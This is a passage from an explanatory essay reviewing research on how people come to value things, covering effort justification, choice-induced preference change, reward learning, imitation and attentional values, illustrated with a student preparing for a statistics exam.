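The severe group might also have liked the discussion for some other reason, such as relief that the reading was over. In *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson modified the experiment to rule out several alternative explanations, and people again liked the group more after a severe initiation. In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (2013), Kamau repeated the experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward just for completing the initiation. How much the severity mattered depended on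 whether they had received the reward.

### Discomfort or inference?

Aronson and Mills explained their result by cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger had published in 1957. According to the theory, people find it uncomfortable to hold thoughts that clash, and they adjust one of them to relieve the discomfort. A woman in the severe group knew that she had gone through something unpleasant to join, and she could hear that the discussion was worthless. The reading had been too embarrassing for her to tell herself it wasn't so bad, so she persuaded herself that the discussion was better than it was. The women in the mild group had little to justify, which would explain why their ratings were close to those of the women who had read nothing.

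The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on discomfort. He thought that we often learn what we like in the same way we learn what other people like, by observing behavior, especially when our feelings are vague. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, illustrate this self-perception theory with a shopper who can't tell whether she likes a certain shampoo. She remembers buying it before, concludes she must have had a good reason, and buys it again. A woman in the severe group might similarly have reasoned that she wouldn't have read those words aloud for a group she didn't want to join.

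On Bem's account, people apply the method of revealed preference to themselves, and they can make the same mistakes as any other observer. The shopper may have forgotten that she was in a hurry that day or that the shampoo was discounted. The woman in the severe group overlooked the fact that almost everyone asked to do the reading agreed. Her own agreement therefore showed little about how much she wanted to join.

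The initiation experiment can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that a severe initiation will increase liking. Kamau's reward doesn't distinguish them either, because a woman rewarded for the reading had less need to justify it and also less reason to infer from it that she wanted to join the group. Varying how dull the discussion is would help. If it is fascinating, it doesn't clash with the memory of the initiation, so under dissonance theory a woman has no reason to raise her opinion of it, but under Bem's theory she could still infer from what she went through that she must have wanted to join.

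### Ratings that move apart by themselves

Most research on this subject has studied choosing rather than suffering. In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. A participant rates or ranks a set of objects, chooses between two that she placed close together, and then rates or ranks them all again. She usually places the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. For about fifty years psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

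Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), objected that people's ratings will move apart after a choice even if their preferences never change, provided the ratings are slightly inaccurate. Suppose a woman's liking for a Monet print is 7 out of 10 and her liking for a Van Gogh is 5, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. A quarter of the time, she will rate both prints at 6. An experimenter looking for two prints that she likes equally will then ask her to choose between them, and she will take the Monet, which she has preferred all along. When she rates them again, her ratings will be two points apart on average, 7 for the Monet and 5 for the Van Gogh, though she likes each print as much as before.

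Chen and Risen found the same problem in an experiment with four-year-olds by Louisa Egan and colleagues. Each child chose between two stickers, A and B, that she had seemed to like equally. If she chose A, she then chose between B and a third sticker, C, that she had seemed to like just as much. The children took B only 37% of the time, and Egan and colleagues inferred that rejecting B had made them like it less. But suppose each child already had a slight preference among the stickers. A child who chose A over B probably ranked them ABC, ACB or CAB. C comes before B in two of these three orders, so we should expect her to take B about a third of the time even if rejecting it didn't change how much she liked it.

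Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that ratings will spread apart whenever they are inaccurate and choices partly reflect stable preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) that the proof is wrong as it stands, though part of the result can be saved. The objection doesn't depend on the general proof, because one case like the Monet is enough to show that ratings can move apart without any change in preference. Chen and Risen also found the effect in real people.

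In the first experiment, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked 15 art prints twice. After the first ranking, half of them chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, as in Brehm's design. In the second ranking, the two prints were an average of 2.20 places further apart, in favour of the one they had chosen. The other half chose only after the second ranking, but their prints had already moved 1.75 places further apart, in favour of the one they would go on to choose. The choice can't have caused this shift, because they hadn't yet made it. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved 1.94 places further apart for those who chose between the two rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

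This objection does not apply to the initiation experiment because nearly every woman agreed to the test. If a quarter of the severe group had refused, the women who remained would have been unusually eager to join, and that eagerness alone might have explained their high ratings.

### Choices that reveal nothing

One way to answer Chen and Risen is to subtract, as they did, the change in ratings that occurs before any choice. Several later experiments found an additional effect of choosing, though others did not. Another way is to lead people to believe they made a choice they didn't make. Some experimenters told participants that they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, when a computer had picked one at random. Others used a card trick to hand a participant the option she had rejected as if it were the one she had chosen. People's ratings still tended to move in favour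 of what they believed they had chosen, which their earlier preferences can't explain.

In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) reaches the same conclusion. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports a new experiment in which participants compared the items directly, and finds no evidence that choosing changed their preferences. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports the effect in infants too young to talk, based on seven experiments with 189 of them. If that is right, the effect can't depend on wanting to look consistent to an experimenter. Overall, choosing probably does change ratings, but by less than psychologists thought before 2010.

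It is less clear that choosing an option changes what people do when money is at stake. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested this with lotteries. One lottery gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Some participants chose between this lottery and a clearly worse version, such as one with only a 27% chance of £4.70. Others chose between it and a clearly better version. This let the experimenters randomly assign who would choose the original lottery and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone. Everyone then chose between the original and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70.

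Each person did this for eight lotteries, and could win real money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had registered their plan in advance, and they analysed the 586 people who always took the clearly better lottery in the first stage. On average, people who had chosen the original lotteries later preferred them to the new ones 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them.

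So merely choosing something doesn't seem to make people choose it again. But the experiment lacked the conditions that the two psychological theories rely on. Nobody had to give up anything attractive in the first stage, so there was no dissonance to relieve. And anyone who likes money would have made the same choices, so a sensible participant could infer nothing about her own tastes from them. The result is reassuring for an economist estimating attitudes to risk, but less so for someone who wants to know what an exam means to a student, because the student may have only a vague idea herself.

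If choosing does change preferences, tests of consistency are also weaker evidence of what someone preferred before choosing. Suppose a shopper likes coffee and bread equally, tosses a coin in the first week, and buys coffee. If buying it makes her like it more, she will choose coffee every week after that, and her purchases will fit a ranking that puts coffee above bread. An observer could use that ranking to predict her later purchases correctly, but would be wrong to think it explains the first one, which the coin decided.

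### Choosing, succeeding and squeezing

Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2019), in *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, separated the effect of choosing something from the effects of working for it and getting it. Their 63 participants arrived hungry and rated how much they wanted to eat each of 120 or 150 snacks. The experimenters then assigned a level of force to each of 90 snacks, and participants could try to win a snack by squeezing a handgrip that hard for a few seconds. Some levels were beyond their strength, so they sometimes tried and failed, like Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. They then rated the snacks again, and repeated the squeezing and rating once more.

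To deal with Chen and Risen's objection, Vinckier and colleagues compared a model in which each snack has a fixed value, and the ratings vary around it by chance, with models in which past actions change the value. In the fullest model, each round of squeezing adds the following amount to the value of a snack:

change in value = b₁ × choice + b₂ × success + b₃ × force + b₄.

Here choice is 1 if the person tried for the snack and −1 if she declined, and success is 1 if she won it and −1 if she tried and failed. Force is how hard she squeezed compared with her other successes. The last term allows for general changes such as growing hunger. When the researchers applied this analysis to simulated people whose values never changed, they correctly found almost no effect.

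In the real participants, trying for a snack raised its value relative to declining it, and winning it raised its value relative to trying and failing. These changes affected later attempts as well as later ratings, so people weren't just giving answers that made them look consistent. The model in which the changes affected both was the best of those compared, though Vinckier and colleagues estimated that it best described only about half the population.

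How hard people squeezed for a snack made no consistent difference to how much they came to like it. Effort justification predicts that they would like it more after squeezing harder. Vinckier and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the experimenters set the force each snack required, so people could infer little from their own effort about how much they wanted the snack. Vinckier and colleagues also cite experiments in which people came to prefer shapes they associated with working harder for the same reward.

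Their warning makes sense if people infer what they value from what they do, as Bem thought. It is less convincing as a defence of dissonance theory, because the women in the initiation experiment hadn't set the severity either. A defender of the theory could say that a few seconds of squeezing, like the mild initiation, is too small a sacrifice to need justifying.

It is also puzzling how people could learn their values from their own actions. If someone chose a snack because she liked it, the choice shouldn't tell her anything new. Vinckier and colleagues suggest that the brain may have separate systems for choosing and for keeping track of values. The tracking system starts with a rough estimate and corrects it when the choosing system, after a closer look, makes an unexpected choice. This is speculative, but it would explain why difficult choices change people's ratings more than easy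 ones do.

### When a valuable goal looks harder

Value can also change how much effort a person expects to need. *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more* (Bioud, Tasu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 46 people watched a cartoon figure run along a route and estimated how much energy the route would take on a treadmill. Each route came with a sum of money unrelated to its difficulty. Although the participants had been trained to make these estimates and were paid for accuracy, they judged a route to be harder when it came with more money. The researchers had expected people to underestimate the effort needed for an attractive goal.

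A second experiment tested some explanations for the effect. Participants might have assumed that better-paid work is usually harder, so the experimenters showed them a slot machine that picked the route and the money separately, but the effect remained. Music that participants found exciting didn't change their estimates, so excitement about the money was probably not responsible. The threat of losing money also made routes seem harder, so pleasant feelings weren't the cause either.

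Bioud and colleagues think that people mix up the effort a goal requires with the effort they are willing to make for it. In one of their two models, a person works out the greatest effort that the reward would justify, and her estimate is

γ × actual effort + (1 − γ) × greatest justified effort,

where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, a route takes 4 units of effort, and the greatest effort worth making for a reward is its square root. For a reward of 25 she would accept at most 5 units, so she estimates the route at 4.1. For a reward of 100 she would accept 10, and she estimates the same route at 4.6. In the other model, she mixes up the effort required with the effort that would best secure the reward. The data fitted both models about equally well.

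The effect was small, and the experiments were about running. Bioud and colleagues expect a similar effect for mental effort, but they haven't tested it. If they are right, the observer who offered Nina £2 to solve a puzzle could misjudge both what solving it was worth to her without the prize and her cost parameter k. Both were 4, so she made an effort of 0.5 before he offered the £2. The offer should have raised this to 0.75, from which he could work out both numbers. Suppose instead that the prize makes the puzzle look harder, and she acts as if her k were 4.5. Her effort then rises only to 6/9, or about 0.67, and he will calculate that both numbers are 6.

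The student's sympathetic observer could also use this result. If an exam looks harder the more it matters, caring about it gives the student a reason to study but also puts her off. Bioud and colleagues suggest that depressed people may give up on attractive goals partly because the goals look so demanding.

### Interest before effort

None of this shows that values usually come from effort. Milyavskaya, Galla and colleagues (2021), in *More Effort, Less Fatigue*, found evidence that interest in a subject leads people to work harder at it. Students saw four digits one at a time, had to remember them, and chose whether to add 1 to each (the easier version) or 3 (the harder one), so that 3629 became 4730 or 6952. In the first study, the 63 students chose the harder version 37% of the time on average, and those who liked maths chose it more often. Believing that they were good at maths made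 no significant difference.

The researchers had asked students about maths only after the task, and fifteen minutes of choosing hard sums might lead a student to conclude that she likes maths. So they asked 158 other students beforehand, and liking maths again predicted harder choices. These students already liked or disliked maths before the experiment, but some may have come to like it by working at it in school.

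Rewards might also change how people feel about effort itself. According to the theory of learned industriousness, which Bioud and colleagues mention, people who are regularly rewarded for effort come to associate it with reward. They might then find effort of any kind less unpleasant. In the puzzle example, this would lower k without changing the value of the goal. A student from a school that praised hard work might therefore study longer than a classmate who cares just as much about the exam.

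### How to tell them apart

Suppose a history lecturer asks her students to rate their interest in a topic from 0 to 10, and considers only those who answer 5. They may write either a long essay on it or a short one. She divides them into two groups at random. One group choose an essay, write it, and then rate their interest again. The other group rate their interest again before they know about the essays, and choose afterwards. The average ratings might be as follows:

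| | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the long essay, then rated | 5 | 7 |
| Wrote the short essay, then rated | 5 | 4 |
| Rated, then chose the long essay | 5 | 6 |
| Rated, then chose the short essay | 5 | 4 |

In the first group, those who wrote the long essay end up three points more interested than those who wrote the short one. In the second group, those who go on to choose the long essay are already two points more interested before anyone has chosen or written anything. So two of the three points are an earlier difference in interest that the first rating missed and the choice of essay revealed, and only the third point is new. If the second group had shown a gap of three points, the long essay would have been only evidence of an earlier interest, whereas if it had shown no gap, the essays would have created the whole difference.

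The new point could come from choosing the long essay or from writing it. To separate these, the lecturer could ask some students for a rating after they choose but before they start. She could also have everyone agree to write whichever essay they are assigned and then draw lots, as Aronson and Mills in effect did. If some students dropped out on drawing the long essay, those who stayed would be the keener ones, and she would be misled again. Those who write the long essay will also have read more, and may have found the topic more interesting than they expected. That would be an ordinary reason to value it more, without dissonance or self-perception. She could check for this by giving both groups the same reading.

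The observers have only one student and can't randomise, but they can look at timing. If she turned down a weekend away before she had opened the statistics book, the work can't explain why, and she probably cared about the exam already. If she began only because her flatmate was studying, and first turned down an invitation after twenty hours of work, the work may have made her care. The sceptical observer may be right that she doesn't care much about the exam, but that may be partly because she actually studied for only three hours.

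## Where do values come from, if choices do not define them?

The doctor who inferred measles from a rash needed other evidence to confirm it. If she had known that the patient had shared a room with someone who had measles, she would have had reason to expect the disease before any rash appeared. Similarly, an observer who knew how people come to value things could infer from the student's past or present state what she probably values, and then see whether she chooses accordingly. Proposed sources of values include effort justification, reward, bodily needs, other people's example and habits of attention.

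### What sets the reward signal?

Several of these proposals use reinforcement learning, a mathematical theory of how animals and machines learn from reward. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each situation leads to, and corrects it when things turn out better or worse than expected. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. If r is the reward and V stands for the mouse's estimates, its error when the cheese arrives is

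error = r + V(cheese) − V(sound),

and it adds this error to V(sound). V(cheese) covers any further reward that the cheese leads to.

Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1 and leads to nothing else. Both estimates start at 0, so the first error is 1, and V(sound) rises to 1. After that the mouse expects the cheese, and the error is 0. If the cheese stops coming, the error is −1, and V(sound) falls back to 0.

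An observer who knows which sounds have come before cheese can therefore predict, before the mouse has chosen anything, that it will value this sound. The doctor had the same kind of evidence. But the observer has assumed that cheese gives a reward of 1.

When the learner is a machine, a programmer decides what counts as a reward. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nobody does this for an animal. An animal senses the taste of an apple as it senses any other information, and has to work out what the taste is worth. They call this the "reward paradox". Evolution clearly fixed something for hunger and fatigue, but a fixed list of rewarding things isn't enough to solve the paradox, because a hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, is nervous about an exam or is a vegetarian.

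### Hunger, thirst and distance

Juechems and Summerfield propose that an animal represents its current state and a desired state, and that reward is progress from one to the other:

reward = distance before − distance after.

They adapt this idea from Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's theory of bodily needs. With two needs, the distance could be the ordinary straight-line distance on a map whose axes are food and water:

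distance = √(food shortfall² + water shortfall²).

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, so its distance from the desired state is 5. A unit of food would reduce the distance to 4.47 and is worth 0.53. A unit of water would reduce it to 4.24 and is worth 0.76, so the animal drinks. If it has only water, each further unit is worth less:

| Water drunk | Distance | Value of the last unit |
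|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.16 |

If food is also available, the animal should start to prefer it after two units of water, when a unit of food is worth 0.78. The formula also implies that the animal prefers mixtures. When it is 3 units short of both, one unit of each is worth 1.41, but two units of food are worth only 1.08.

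In this case the observer has good evidence apart from the animal's choices. He can control how long the animal goes without water, and he can safely assume that its desired level of water is innate. He then predicts what it will choose.

A 1992 experiment by Balleine, described in Rigoli's *On the origin of the reward function* (2026), complicates the prediction. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and Balleine then let some of them eat their fill. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when pressing no longer produced food, but stopped after a few tries when it did. They had eaten this food only when hungry, and seem to have needed to taste it when full to learn that it was worth little to them then. Juechems and Summerfield can accommodate this, because they think animals learn which things bring them closer to the desired state. But the observer then has to know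 what the animal has learned as well as what it needs.

Another complication is that animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which doesn't nourish them. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

### Targets for marks and money

Juechems and Summerfield's main proposal is that people also acquire desired states for things such as money, health and professional status. For example, a school student who decides to become a lawyer has a reason to get into law school, and therefore to study hard for her exams and turn down an evening with friends. She doesn't have to compare every possible future and pick the most rewarding one.

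In one experiment, people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended about equally on how many of each animal was on offer and on which animal they were short of. But the experimenters created the goal of a balanced zoo by paying for it, so the result shows how people pursue a goal, not how they acquire one.

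The account makes a distinctive prediction about effort. Suppose the student expects a mark of 52 and is aiming for 55. If her lecturer announces that everyone will get three extra marks, she has reached her target and should stop studying. A classmate who wants as many marks as possible, and values each one equally, should study as much as before. Some taxi drivers seem to behave like the student, going home once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when customers are plentiful.

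But if an observer learns the student's target only from when she stops studying, he can't use the target to explain why she stopped. Three hours of study would fit a target of 55 if that is enough time to reach it, or a target of 70 if she finds the work very hard. Nobody can measure her desired mark the way they could measure dehydration.

Juechems and Summerfield see a related circularity in their own account. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people choose goals for the reward they will bring. But if reward is just progress towards a goal, people can't choose their goals that way. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people derive complex goals from simple needs, or pick them up from friends and advertising. They admit that they don't know how people set goals, and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary.

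### The regress

De Font-Reaulx turns this gap into an objection. On what he calls the goal-based view, reward consists in achieving what a person wants for its own sake, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Nobody is born with that goal, so people must acquire it, and the natural explanation is that they learn it. But in this theory, learning means getting better at getting something. If that something is an earlier goal, we still have to explain how the person acquired the earlier goal.

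The regress would stop if the earliest goals were innate. De Font-Reaulx uses "nativism" for the view that reward consists only of innate signals from things like food, sex and injury. He objects that this view makes science and love mere means of producing those signals. He also objects that it implies the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signals directly, whereas most people regard such behaviour, like compulsive scrolling, as something gone wrong.

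De Font-Reaulx's own proposal separates the reward signal from what the agent is after. He thinks the signal is evidence about "basic value", a quantity that the mind tries to estimate and secure, much as a pattern of light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. People who reach for the object aren't trying to change the pattern. On this view, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though the taste is the same. The estimate can be wrong if the signals are consistently misleading. If basic value lay in healthy eating but the signal responded to sugar, no amount of experience would correct the estimate.

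The proposal avoids the regress because the thing the agent is after never changes. It is less clear how an observer could find out what that thing is. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and says we could explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy. But we would have to learn from what moves Kurt that he is after holiness. An observer could make some progress by changing Kurt's beliefs. If Kurt loses interest in a relic on hearing that it is a fake, he wasn't after its appearance, but he might still have been after its age or his neighbours' admiration.

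Another way to answer the regress is to deny that people acquire goals by trying to secure anything. They might acquire them by association or by copying. The drawback is that acquiring a goal would then not involve discovering that it was worth having.

### Coming to value a means for itself

Rigoli's account is of this kind. He asks how things that were once neutral, or useful only as a means, become ends, which a person values in themselves. One way is conditioned reinforcement. If a light regularly comes on before food arrives, a rat will later press a lever that only turns on the light. This doesn't show that the light has become an end, because the rat may be pressing in the hope of food.

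An experimenter can separate the two by making the food worthless. Parkinson and colleagues did this in a 2005 study that Rigoli reviews. Their rats first learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made the rats sick, so they came to dislike the sugar water. When the rats were later given a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, they still pressed it. Rigoli concludes that they had come to value the cue for itself.

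The rats chose to press the lever, but the explanation for that choice is their history with the cue, not another choice. The experimenters had decided what the cue would precede, so they had reason to expect the rats to value it before any rat touched the lever. A defender of the exclusivity claim would have to ignore this history.

In an earlier experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After Rescorla made the food unattractive, they stopped reacting to the light as a sign of food but still reacted to the tone. Rigoli infers that the light was still partly a means to food, while the value of the tone, which had never come directly before food, had become independent of it. This conclusion about value may be too strong, because Rescorla measured the animals' reactions to the tone, not whether they would work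 to hear it.

Rigoli suggests that animals evolved to value means for their own sake because it simplifies planning. Just wanting money is easier than working out every way it might lead to food, which would be like calculating every line of play in chess.

It is harder to say how people come to value something abstract. Rigoli imagines a person who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents. She might generalise from these, come to value tradition itself and pursue it in new situations. Similarly, a student whose teachers praised her for sums, puzzles and graphs might come to value being good at maths. Rigoli stresses that nobody has tested this idea.

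### Taking over other people's ends

People also learn by watching others. In a 1963 experiment, Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children a film of someone attacking a doll. Children were more likely to attack the doll themselves if they had seen the attacker rewarded, and less likely if they had seen the attacker punished. Rigoli thinks these children probably learned only a means of getting rewards, which they already liked.

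Rigoli is more interested in a 1961 experiment in which children watched an attacker whom nobody rewarded or punished. The children still copied the attack later, when there was no obvious social advantage in doing so. Rigoli thinks they inferred what the attacker wanted and came to want it too, a process he calls imitative incentive learning. Unlike conditioning, it doesn't require anything rewarding to accompany the new goal.

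Other studies don't support the idea that people acquire ends by imitation, although they appear to. In one, some people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money more keenly themselves. But this happened only to people who already cared about money, so the story seems to have reminded them of a goal rather than given them a new one. To show that people acquire an end by imitation, an experimenter would need to start with something the participants don't value at all.

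If Rigoli is right, the company the student keeps is evidence of what she values. An observer who knew that her flatmate loved statistics would have some reason to expect her to become interested in it too, although people also choose flatmates who share their interests.

### Learning a value one knows to be empty

In these examples, people learn to value things that usually lead to something good or once did. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, tested whether people also learn to value things they know are irrelevant. In their first experiment, 504 people repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes, on the left and right of a screen, and sometimes won a coin. Each colour had its own chance of winning, which drifted over time. The computer randomly chose which colour appeared on each side, so a shape's side did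 not affect its chance of winning.

The experimenters made sure that people knew this. They told roughly half of them a story in which a wizard buys leaves of certain colours and the wind decides where each leaf lands. Everyone had to get every question right on a quiz about the rules before starting.

To detect learning about sides, Ben-Artzi and colleagues looked at trials where both colours differed from those on the previous trial. On these trials, the previous result should not have affected which side people chose. People who heard the story chose the same side again 47% of the time after winning and 44% after losing. In the other group, the figures were 48% and 43%.

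Practice didn't remove the effect. Another 158 people did the task on three consecutive days, and on the third day they relied on sides at least as much as they had on the first. The experimenters then reversed the roles, so that the side determined the chance of winning and colour didn't affect it. People repeated a colour 61% of the time after winning and 47% after losing. Similar effects appeared when the chosen side or colour was no longer on the screen as people saw their result, so they weren't just associating the coin with what was in front of them.

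This learning probably cost people money, because those who relied more on the irrelevant feature chose the better option less often and won smaller bonuses. Simulated players showed the same pattern. People with lower working memory capacity were more prone to learn this way. Ben-Artzi and colleagues can't rule out that a few people misunderstood the task despite the quiz, but misunderstandings should have become rarer over the three days.

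An observer who saw only which side people chose might infer that they liked the left. The participants would deny it, and choosing the left did in fact gain them nothing. The result is also a problem for de Font-Reaulx's view that people can discount a misleading signal once they know where it comes from, as they can with an optical illusion. The participants knew that the side was irrelevant but only partly discounted it.

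In this experiment, as in Parkinson's, the reason for the choice is independent of the choice itself. Chance determined which side had recently produced a reward, and the experimenters could use that to predict what people would do next.

### Choices without stored values

Ben-Artzi and colleagues describe their participants as assigning a value to each side, but winning may instead have just made people more likely to repeat what they had done. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv argue that much of choice works like this. They accept that people can calculate the worth of an apple and an orange on a single scale, but doubt that people normally do. They think the brain may instead learn directly which action to take.

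They illustrate this with a learner that can take four actions, which produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It strengthens an action when the result is better than expected and weakens it when the result is worse. After enough practice, the strengths might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner then always takes the third action, which is sensible, but the strengths don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first. An observer would infer that the learner preferred the third action to the fourth.

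People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won money more often and which of two others lost money less often. When they later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to take the losing one. It had been the right choice in its own pair, but a person who had stored what each option was worth would have taken the winning one.

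The idea casts doubt on the inference from effort to value, because the theory of the expected value of control needs effort costs and outcome values on one scale. Hayden and Niv describe a shopper who deliberates over brands of tuna for so long that her time is worth more than she could save. They take this as a sign of how badly people compare time with money. If the student has never compared a good mark with an evening's strain, we can't infer from her three hours that she judged the mark to be worth the strain.

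Neuroscientists have looked for values in the brain, and many studies report cells whose activity rises with the value of what is on offer, particularly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Hayden and Niv object that researchers calculate this value from the animal's choices, so anything else that affects choice, such as attention, will also correlate with it. To show that a cell tracks value and not preference, a researcher would need a case where the two differ, but preference is her only measure of value. Hayden and Niv see the same danger in explaining changes of mind by values that shift with recent events. If any choice can be explained this way, value adds nothing to a list of those events.

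Hayden and Niv suggest a test that would help show whether cells track value on a single scale. If they do, they should respond to two signals that each promise 0.1 ml of juice the same way they respond to one signal that promises 0.2 ml. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had tried it.

Their argument still leaves a role for value. The learner with four actions has to register that three drops of juice are better than one, or it would have no basis for strengthening one action over another. So even if the brain stores no values for the options, something has to make juice rewarding, and the question Juechems and Summerfield raised is still open.

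### Values in what a person considers

Before people can compare options, they have to think of them. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that part of what a person values lies in how she divides up the possibilities. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist who sees nothing wrong with mixing meat and dairy. But when Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Meat or dairy?", and she still counts her days from sunset. Someone who asked "Spicy or mild?" might end up with a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that in one sense she still values her old way of life.

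An opponent could say that Masha's questions are only a trace of what she used to value. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. A designer will make a robot represent the height of the hedges in a maze if its job is to trim them, but can omit height if its job is to find the way out. The designer's goal determines what the robot represents, so the representation adds nothing to that goal. She argues that people are different because the ways they divide things up also come from language, culture and their own past, and change more slowly than what they find rewarding.

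Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always takes the best option for birds among those he considers. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single- and double-glazed and picks double because it is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters far more, but he doesn't think to sort the windows by coating. On the usual view, Hamza values birds and plans badly. Aronowitz thinks that if he regularly overlooks what matters to birds, he is ambivalent about them.

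This gives the student's sceptical observer a new argument. The student never used the past papers, and one defence was that people who care about something often pursue it inefficiently. But if she only asks herself "Study or go out?", and never "Which kind of study would help?", Aronowitz might say that she doesn't wholly care about the exam. On this view, though, too much may count as valuing. In a third example, Zaid picks up bird-friendly distinctions from his brother just by planning things with him. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, but she isn't sure that others will find this intuitive.

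Psychologists can study how people divide things up without asking them to choose between goods. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers did so more often than German speakers when a moving figure changed direction, which fits the way French tends to use a new verb at that point. But Aronowitz had found no study of whether old values survive in how people divide things up, as they are supposed to in Masha. These divisions are also weak evidence of values, since many different goals could make the same division useful. Still, the method provides evidence about what the options were, which revealed preference takes for granted.

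Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, also looks at what happens before the choice. Suppose he makes a witty remark to colleagues instead of staying silent. Much earlier, he had decided to look out for witty things to say, which he calls adopting an attentional policy. He thinks that this decision reveals more about him than the remark does. Since a person can't attend to everything, adopting one policy means giving up others, so attentional policies, like effort, involve a tradeoff.

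Edelman reserves the word "values" for policies that a person sees as part of something good, and not only as a means to a result. A driver's policy of watching the road doesn't qualify, because he follows it to avoid crashing and would gladly let a machine do it. Someone who has decided to be honest with friends may have noticed benefits too, but she thinks of honesty as part of what a good friendship is, so her policy is a value. Edelman proposes to identify values by interview. The interviewer asks the person for recent occasions on which she looked for chances to be honest, and for her reasons, then asks whether she would hand the task over to a clone if the results were the same.

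The interviewer could ask the student whether she would accept a good mark without learning any statistics. If she would, and would be glad to have her evenings back, her attention to statistics serves some other end, such as a degree or a job. If she would rather do the work, statistics may be one of her values. Two students who put in the same hours could differ in this way, so the hours alone would not distinguish them.

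The interview is evidence beyond what the student chose, but Edelman admits that it requires more insight and eloquence than choosing does and is much harder to verify. He says that his signs of a value almost always agree, but he reports no data. Part of the interview concerns an imaginary choice, so a defender of the exclusivity claim could try to replace it with a real one. The account also leaves some values unexplained, because a person who values honesty as part of friendship must already value friendship.

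Dietrich and List's *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013) gives a formal account of how preferences change. They propose that a person ranks options by whichever properties of the options currently motivate her. Suppose that on Friday the student thinks only about pleasure, and prefers a film to an evening of statistics. Then a friend mentions the exam, the usefulness of studying starts to motivate her too, and she now prefers to study. Her preference has changed, but she may have ranked usefulness above pleasure all along.

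Their theory sets two conditions. She must be indifferent between options that share all the properties that motivate her. Her ranking of two options must also stay the same if she starts to be motivated by a further property that neither option has. For example, starting to care about being outdoors couldn't affect her choice between a film and a textbook, since both would keep her inside. Given a technical assumption about which sets of properties can motivate her, Dietrich and List prove that her preferences meet these conditions exactly when one fixed ranking of combinations of properties generates them all.

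This makes changes of preference testable, as long as the observer has an independent way to tell which properties motivate her. He could ask her, or remind her of the exam himself. If he can add a new motivating property whenever she changes her mind, he can explain anything, just as he could by redescribing her options. The theory also explains only how her preferences change, not where her ranking of usefulness above pleasure comes from.

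### When the university cancels the exam

Suppose the student has been studying statistics every evening, and the university then cancels the exam and passes everyone. She keeps working through problems for an hour a night. Her effort can no longer improve her mark, and the accounts explain it differently.

| Source of the value | Why she carries on | What an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Praise and good marks followed statistics so often that she now values it for itself | Her past marks, and who praised her |
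| Imitation | She took the interest over from someone else | Whom she spent time with before she began |
| Distance to a goal | She wants to know a certain amount and doesn't yet | How much she knows, but not how much she wants to know |
| Evidence of basic value | Earlier rewards suggested that statistics was worth doing, and the cancellation doesn't suggest otherwise | Whether she loses interest on learning that the earlier marks were a clerical error |
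| Division of possibilities | She still sorts her evenings into study and time off | How she describes and remembers her week |
| Policy of attention | Working things out is part of the life she wants | Her answers in an interview |
| Motivating properties | The problems still strike her as interesting | What she does when someone draws her attention to something else |
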